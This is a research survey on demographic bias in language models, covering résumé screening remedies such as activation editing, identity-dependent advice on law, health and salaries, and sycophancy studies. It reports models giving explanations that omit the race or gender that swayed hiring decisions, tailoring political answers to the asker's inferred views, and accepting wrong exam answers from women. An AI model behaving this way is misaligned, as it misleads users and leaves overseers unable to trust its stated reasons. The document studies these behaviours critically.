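An institution can delete names, pronouns and other demographic details before the model sees an application. This takes little effort and works with any model, but other details often reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, stating that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. When the prompt included Meta's company description, models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, where most students are White.

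A college can also signal prestige or location. However, the gap shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other data, so race probably explains much of the gap. Deleting the college as well would remove evidence about the applicant's education.

Some decisions require demographic details. A patient's sex can change the likely diagnosis, and an employer can't accommodate religious dress it doesn't know about. An institution that never records these details also can't check whether its decisions differ between groups.

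### Instructing the model

Adding an instruction is almost as easy and lets the model keep details that matter for other reasons. With Anthropic's most effective instructions, Claude 2's decisions still correlated with the originals at about 0.92. However, the questions had no agreed right answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the decisions that changed had improved.

The main problem with prompting is that it does not reduce bias reliably. In the emergency cases, it reduced bias in only 67% of GPT-4o's responses. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, some combinations of model, context and instruction still produced gaps of up to 15 percentage points. An employer would have to test its exact prompt and retest it after any change.

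Asking a model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because the reasons can leave out what influenced the decision. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. Its reasoning never cited either as a factor, so a manager who read only the explanations would have seen no sign of their influence.

### Editing activations

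Karvonen and Marks got more consistent results by changing the model's activations directly. They first ran prompts from Anthropic's dataset through each model and averaged the activations for Black and White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction that represents race inside the model, and they found one for gender in the same way. During hiring decisions, they moved every applicant to the midpoint along each direction:

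**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − b) **u**

Here **v** is the original activation, **u** is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction. Suppose the groups average 2 and 6 along the race direction, so b = 4. Applicants at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4, and the part of each activation at right angles to that direction stays the same. The researchers made this change in every layer and at every word or word fragment.

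The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even with company descriptions and a strict hiring standard. It also reduced the gaps that came from college names. The evidence for the edit is stronger than for any of the instructions, because the directions came from short invented cases but still worked on real résumés.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. A company that uses a closed model through its developer's service usually can't make the edit itself, so it would depend on the developer to offer it.

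The experiments covered only race, limited to Black and White applicants, and gender, limited to men and women. An edit for race wouldn't help someone the model rejects because of age, disability or religion, and each further trait would need its own direction and tests. Applying the edit everywhere could also do harm where identity is relevant, for instance by making a diagnostic model less responsive to a patient's sex.

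Of the three remedies, editing activations has the best evidence for screening job applicants with an open-weight model. An employer using a closed model can remove identity details and add an instruction, then test the complete prompt for remaining gaps. Neither approach addresses the advantage of being listed first, which employers can reduce by scoring applicants one at a time or comparing each pair in both orders.

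## Advice to users facing an employer, a doctor or the law

An employee who thinks their employer owes them overtime may ask a chatbot before asking a lawyer. If they are wrongly told that the employer is within the law, they may never complain. Researchers study this kind of advice by asking a model the same question on behalf of users from different groups and comparing the answers.

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) defines *first-person fairness* as fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards someone a model evaluates, such as a job applicant. It suggests that people may use chatbots more to write their own CV than to screen other people's. It focuses on users' first names, which ChatGPT can store and use in later chats. Across hundreds of millions of users, small differences linked to names could reinforce stereotypes, even if no single user could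 detect them. A user sees only one answer and cannot know what someone else would have been told.

This design measures the effect of identity but not of power, because the user is nearly always the weaker party. Some questions would be easy to rewrite so that the parties have equal power. For example, "Can my landlord enter my room without asking?" could become a question about a flatmate. Since the law may treat landlords and flatmates differently, researchers would need to compare how much the answers differ between demographic groups in each version, not the answers themselves.

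### Advice after a real conversation

Kearney and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B on medical advice, legal information, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The real conversations that signalled identity came from PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models that includes each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other details. The researchers paired every question with every conversation, so each model answered each question thousands of times.

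They also balanced the questions so that "yes" wasn't usually the better answer for the user. For instance, each of 50 government benefits appears in two questions, one where the correct answer is "yes" and one where it is "no". Without this balance, a conversation that only made the model say "yes" more often could look like favouritism.

The table shows the main consistent differences. The comparison group is White users for ethnicity and men for gender.

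| Outcome | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advised to seek medical care | More often for most non-White users, less often for users of mixed ethnicity | Same pattern, and less often for non-binary users |
| Legal answer that favours the user | More often for women and non-binary users | More often for Black users, less often for users of mixed ethnicity |
| Told they qualify for a benefit | Less often for women and non-binary users | Less often for women and non-binary users |
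| Liberal answer to a factual question | More often for Hispanic, female and non-binary users, less often for Black users | Same pattern |
| Recommended salary | Lower for non-White users, higher for women | Lower for non-White users, higher for non-binary users |

No group got consistently better or worse answers. Black users got lower salary figures from both models but more favourable legal answers from Qwen3. The models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor, and recommended lower salaries for them given the same job and qualifications.

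The legal questions deal most directly with unequal power, because the user's opponent is typically an employer, a landlord or the police. On these questions, the correlation between the two models' gaps was −0.52 across all the identities tested, so groups that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable answers from the other. The correlations were 0.68 for medical advice and 0.81 for political facts. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence of which users another model would favour in a dispute with an employer.

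The gaps on yes-or-no questions were also small, at around 0.1 or less in log-odds for ethnicity and gender. A difference of 0.1 turns a 50% chance of a "yes" into 52.5%. Yet in some areas the models were sensitive to race or gender on more than half of the questions. One reason is that thousands of conversations make even tiny differences detectable. Another is that, for the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues chose the versions each model was least certain about. Small influences are most likely to change the answers to these questions, so the sensitivity scores would probably be lower on typical questions.

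An earlier conversation also contains more than the user's identity. Some PRISM participants were asked to discuss their values or something controversial, and the vast majority of the Black participants were from Africa. The researchers controlled for the type of conversation but not its subject. Some of the gap between Black and White users could come from what they talked about or where they live. A user who gets a lower salary figure for either reason still loses out, but training the model to ignore race might not help them.

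### Asking what salary to request

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explicit identity labels change salary negotiation advice. The user stated an identity, such as "I am a Hispanic person", and asked what salary to request for a junior or senior specialist job in Denver. The jobs covered five fields, including law and medicine. Four models answered each version of the question 30 times.

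The researchers compared the salaries recommended to men and women, to each pair of four ethnic groups, and to each pair among expatriates, migrants and refugees. These ten pairs, tested across the ten jobs, gave 100 comparisons per model. The recommended salaries differed significantly in 111 of the 400 comparisons (27.8%), whereas chance alone would produce about 20. The models tended to recommend lower salaries to women, people of colour and refugees.

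The researchers then combined the labels that had produced the highest average salaries into one persona and those that had produced the lowest into another. In 35 of 40 tests, the models advised a "Male Asian expatriate" to ask for significantly more than a "Female Hispanic refugee". Because the researchers chose these labels for their extreme results, the comparison shows how much the labels' effects can add up, not how large a typical gap is.

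Migrant status seems to have mattered more than gender or ethnicity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the recommended salary differed significantly by migrant status in 19 of 20 combinations of model and job, by ethnicity in seven and by gender in five. The word "expatriate" often suggests a well-paid professional. The prompt doesn't include the applicant's education or experience, so a model could be using the label to guess at both.

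That guess would be unfair to an experienced refugee, but recommending a lower salary to someone whose qualifications the model already knows is a different problem. Kearney and colleagues' salary questions are a better test of this second problem because they state the user's education and experience. With those details in the prompt, Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men. The two studies also used different models and cues, so the added details may not explain the reversal.

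### Four cues for the same identity

Tonneau and colleagues compared demographic cues using 501 of Kearney and colleagues' prompts on health, salaries and the law. They expanded these to 14,440 prompts by varying details such as the city and the wording. They then added cues for Black and White men and women in the United States, which produced 14.8 million prompts, and had Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 answer them.

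The first cue was a name, in a line such as "User name is Tyrone" that imitates a chatbot's stored memory. The researchers used three lists of 200 names each. The second was an earlier conversation with a real user, taken from PRISM or a similar dataset. The third was an explicit label in the same memory format. For the fourth, they rewrote the question itself in African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, and compared the answers with those to the original wording.

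For each question, they calculated how far a cue moved the average answer from the answer without a cue. They then checked whether two cues moved the same questions in the same direction. A correlation of 1 means the two cues' shifts follow exactly the same pattern across questions, though one cue's shifts may be larger overall or differ from the other's by a constant amount.

| Patterns of change compared | Average correlation |
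|---|---|
| Black users: names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Black users: conversations from two different datasets | 0.92 |
| Black users: names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Black users: conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Black users: dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users: names or conversations | 0.99 |
| Black and White users: explicit labels | 0.89 |

On average, the correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same cue, but only 0.66 within the same group when the cue differed. The pattern of answers therefore depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled.

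The low figure for dialect may be partly noise, because each question had only one dialect version. The average for Black names covers 100 names per question, which smooths out random variation. But the averages for conversations cover as many versions as those for names, and they still correlated with other cues at only about 0.7, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between cues.

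The gap between a model's answers to Black and White users can reverse depending on how the prompt signals race. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model says an employer is breaking the law in 60% of cases when the prompt doesn't signal the user's race. When the prompt includes a name that suggests race, the figure rises to 70% for Black users and 69% for White users. When it includes a label that states race, the figure falls to 50% for Black users and 52% for White users. Adding either cue changes the figure by eight to ten points, but the difference between Black and White users is only one or two. A researcher who used names would conclude that the model slightly favours Black users, and one who used labels would conclude that it slightly favours White users.

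The correlations alone can't show that such reversals happen, because a difference that is the same on every question doesn't affect them. If a model's rate of "yes" answers were five points higher for Black users on every question, the correlation between the groups could still be 1. Comparing the groups' average outcomes gives stronger evidence. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, and the same was true of gender.

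Tonneau and colleagues also estimated that a study with a single cue would get the direction wrong 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. They treated the direction that most cues agreed on as correct, but the majority isn't necessarily right. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but three of the cues were lists of names that produced almost identical results. Dialect disagreed in six of the nine combinations for race, but it may be closer to how some users really write.

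### Why cues disagree

This is partly because some cues signal race more strongly than others. Tonneau and colleagues compared the race that the prompt signalled with the race that the model guessed, and in seven of the nine combinations the guess significantly predicted the answer. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, a guess of "Black" instead of "White" was associated with a difference of $1,239, compared with $238 for the signalled race. But the models rarely guess "Black" unless the prompt says so, so the larger difference may partly reflect an explicit label rather than what the model inferred about the user.

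Cues also change the prompt in ways unrelated to race. An earlier conversation makes it longer and introduces new subjects, and dialect changes its grammar. The prompt's reading level significantly predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never classified a user writing in African American Vernacular English as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. It seems to have responded to the wording without identifying a group.

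This helps explain why Kearney and colleagues found racial gaps after real conversations, while Tonneau and colleagues found almost none with the same kind of cue. Kearney and colleagues included people from many countries and could detect very small differences, while Tonneau and colleagues used only conversations with people in the United States. Tonneau and colleagues also cite Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that the topic of an earlier conversation was an important predictor of the advice that followed. A model may give two groups different advice mainly because they tend to discuss different things.

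Role-play experiments such as Tan and Lee's identify demographic groups with explicit labels. If they used names instead, the gaps between groups might shrink or even reverse. The effect of unequal power on those gaps could also differ between labels and names, but only a study that varied both the type of cue and the balance of power would show whether it does.

Explicit labels are sometimes realistic, however. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot with memory may already have a user's gender or origin from earlier chats. If it stores that information as a sentence, the sentence will look much like the labels in these studies. For users of such products, results with labels may be more relevant than results with a single earlier conversation.

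### Requests to gain or take power

In the studies so far, the user mostly asks for information. Martorell and colleagues instead had users ask for help changing who holds power. In some requests, the user gains power without taking it from anyone. In others, another party loses power but the user gains none. In the rest, the user takes power from someone else. In one of these, a researcher with a new doctorate wants to replace a vote by all contributors to a national archive and become the sole official who sets its terms.

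The 24 models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone's power and 23.6% of requests to take it. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from a single person and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. An employee who wants help to advance without displacing anyone would therefore usually get it.

The experiment varied both how much power the user already had and whether the user was an AI agent, so it can test whether an identity gap depends on that power. In the archive request, the AI version replaces the new doctorate with "a newly deployed AI research agent". For a dominant user, the AI version describes an agent that already runs the core systems.

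The bias against AI agents didn't detectably change with the user's standing in any of the three kinds of power-shifting request. This finding covers only the extra refusals of AI agents, so a bias by race, gender or nationality might still vary with standing. It is also not strong evidence that standing has no effect, because there were only about 56 requests of each kind at each level of standing, and the levels used different stories.

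The bias against AI agents depended on whom the request would affect, though it didn't detectably vary with the user's own standing. When the user wanted to take power from one person, models refused 11.9% of humans and 22.3% of AI agents. When the target was a society, they refused 38.7% of humans and 45.2% of AI agents, a smaller gap in both percentage points and odds.

The nationality comparison is closer to the demographic prompts in other studies. Martorell and colleagues separated the effect of the user's country from that of the target's. Compared with users from the United States, users from China had 36% to 53% higher odds of refusal on the three kinds of power-shifting request, and 37% higher odds on the control requests, which shift no power. The disadvantage for Chinese users was broadly similar whether or not the request shifted power. The dataset also records each user's standing,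 so researchers could check whether this disadvantage is greater for newcomers than for dominant users.

Language can also signal where a user comes from. Averaged over the models, refusal rates differed by at most five percentage points between the eight languages tested, but the differences within a single model were often much larger. Ling 3.0 Flash refused 6% of power-shifting requests in French and 26% in Swahili, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 18% in Spanish and 33% in Chinese. These differences mostly cancel in the average because different models refuse more often in different languages, but they still affect someone who uses only one model. In Swahili, some refusals may reflect a model's poor command of the language rather than reluctance to help.

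### Answers the user seems to want

A model might also give groups different answers because it expects them to want different things. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same political questionnaires with different statements about who was asking. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

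On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' 70% to 77% of the time when the prompt didn't say who was asking. That figure fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model, when the prompt identified the asker as conservative, and rose to between 85% and 93% when it identified the asker as progressive.

For 30 of the most divisive questions, Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the prompt gave no identity, 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. They nearly always described the unidentified asker as a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models' usual answers lean left partly because they are tailored to the kind of person who gives political questionnaires.

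The models may instead have treated the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably had some effect but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because models that started further left moved further right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence, since models that followed such an instruction would all end up in a similar place, and those that started further left would move further. The answers about what the asker wanted are better evidence, although a model's explanation of its answer doesn't always match what caused it.

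Sycophancy could explain some of Kearney and colleagues' results on political facts, such as the more conservative answers for older users. It explains the benefits results less well. Nearly everyone who asks about a benefit hopes to qualify, so a sycophantic model would answer "yes" more often to everyone, which wouldn't explain why women got that answer less often than men. The salary results raise the same problem, unless the models' answers reflect an assumption that some groups expect lower pay.

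Researchers could test whether sycophancy explains the gap in salary advice by having the model predict what answer each user hopes for before it gives advice. If it predicted the same salary figure for women and men but still recommended different ones, sycophancy would be a poor explanation.

A model that told all users what they wanted to hear would show no gap between groups, but its advice could still be harmful. A tenant wrongly told that an eviction is illegal may refuse to leave and then lose in court. Kearney and colleagues measured whether answers were consistent between groups, not whether they were correct, so their test wouldn't detect this problem. Studies of advice to a weaker party should also measure accuracy, because a mistake in the user's favour can harm them more than an unwelcome answer.

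### When advice should depend on identity

Researchers disagree about whether a model should adapt its advice to a user's identity. Sorokovikova and colleagues write that people can't be treated differently because of characteristics such as sex, origin or religion. Tonneau and colleagues count a gap as bias only when the right answer doesn't depend on identity. They call the way a model adapts to members of a group "personalisation".

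The narrower view seems right, because identity sometimes changes what good advice is. As in Wang and colleagues' headwear example, an applicant who asks whether they can keep their head covered at work needs an answer that takes their religion into account. Giving every applicant the same answer would leave some unaware of a right they could use against a more powerful employer.

When a demographic detail changes the user's risks but not the facts, the model should adapt its advice without changing its statement of the law. For example, a worker whose visa depends on their employer might ask whether unpaid overtime is illegal. If the law covers them like any other worker, they should get the same answer as a citizen. But they may have more to lose if the employer retaliates, so it would be useful to suggest that they get immigration advice before complaining.

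Salary advice is harder. If the qualifications are the same, it would be better to give everyone the same figure to request at the start of a negotiation, and to warn those who may face discrimination about how an employer might respond. The user could then decide whether to take the risk. Someone might defend a lower figure for a refugee on the grounds that employers are likely to offer refugees less and that a refugee who asks for too much could lose the job, but a low request can make the lower pay more likely.

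When a model adapts its answer to a user's identity, the answer can also seem kind but leave out something useful. Sorokovikova and colleagues had users state their gender, give an answer to an exam question and ask whether it was correct. Wherever the models' verdicts differed significantly by gender, they accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong ones. A woman preparing for a professional exam would be worse off because the model would be less likely to correct her mistakes.

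The case for tailoring is also much stronger when the user chooses to mention their identity. A model that guesses will often be wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, recognised Black users from their names in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. Tailoring based on such guesses would miss many of the people it was meant to help and sometimes reach people outside the group. When identity matters to the answer, the model can ask about it or explain how the answer would differ, which also lets users see why they are getting particular advice.
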